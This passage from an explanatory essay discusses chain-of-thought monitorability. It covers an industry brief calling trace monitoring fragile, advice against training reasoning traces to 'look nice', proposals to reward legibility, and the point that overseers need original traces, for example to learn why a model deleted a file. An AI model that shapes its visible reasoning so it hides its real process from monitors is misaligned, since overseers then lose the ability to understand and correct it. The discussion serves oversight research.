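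This is why the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls trace monitoring promising but fragile. The forum, an industry body, recommends that developers test how easy their models are to monitor and, other things being equal, avoid training traces to "look nice". Emmons and colleagues likewise advise against using their scores as a training goal. Roytburg and colleagues, however, suggest that future work could reward legibility alongside correctness. Standard reward models currently give little incentive for legibility, since their scores had almost no correlation with transfer.

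Whether to train a model to write readable reasoning depends on what the overseer needs the text for. Training for readability makes sense when the overseer wants to check a proof, since that requires clear steps but not knowledge of how the model found them. An overseer who wants to know why a model deleted a file needs the original trace, even if it is untidy. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a separate, readable justification, which could serve both purposes as long as the overseer can still see the original trace. Outsiders who use the leading commercial models usually can't see it because, as Roytburg and colleagues point out, the companies release only summaries, which are already synthetic observations.
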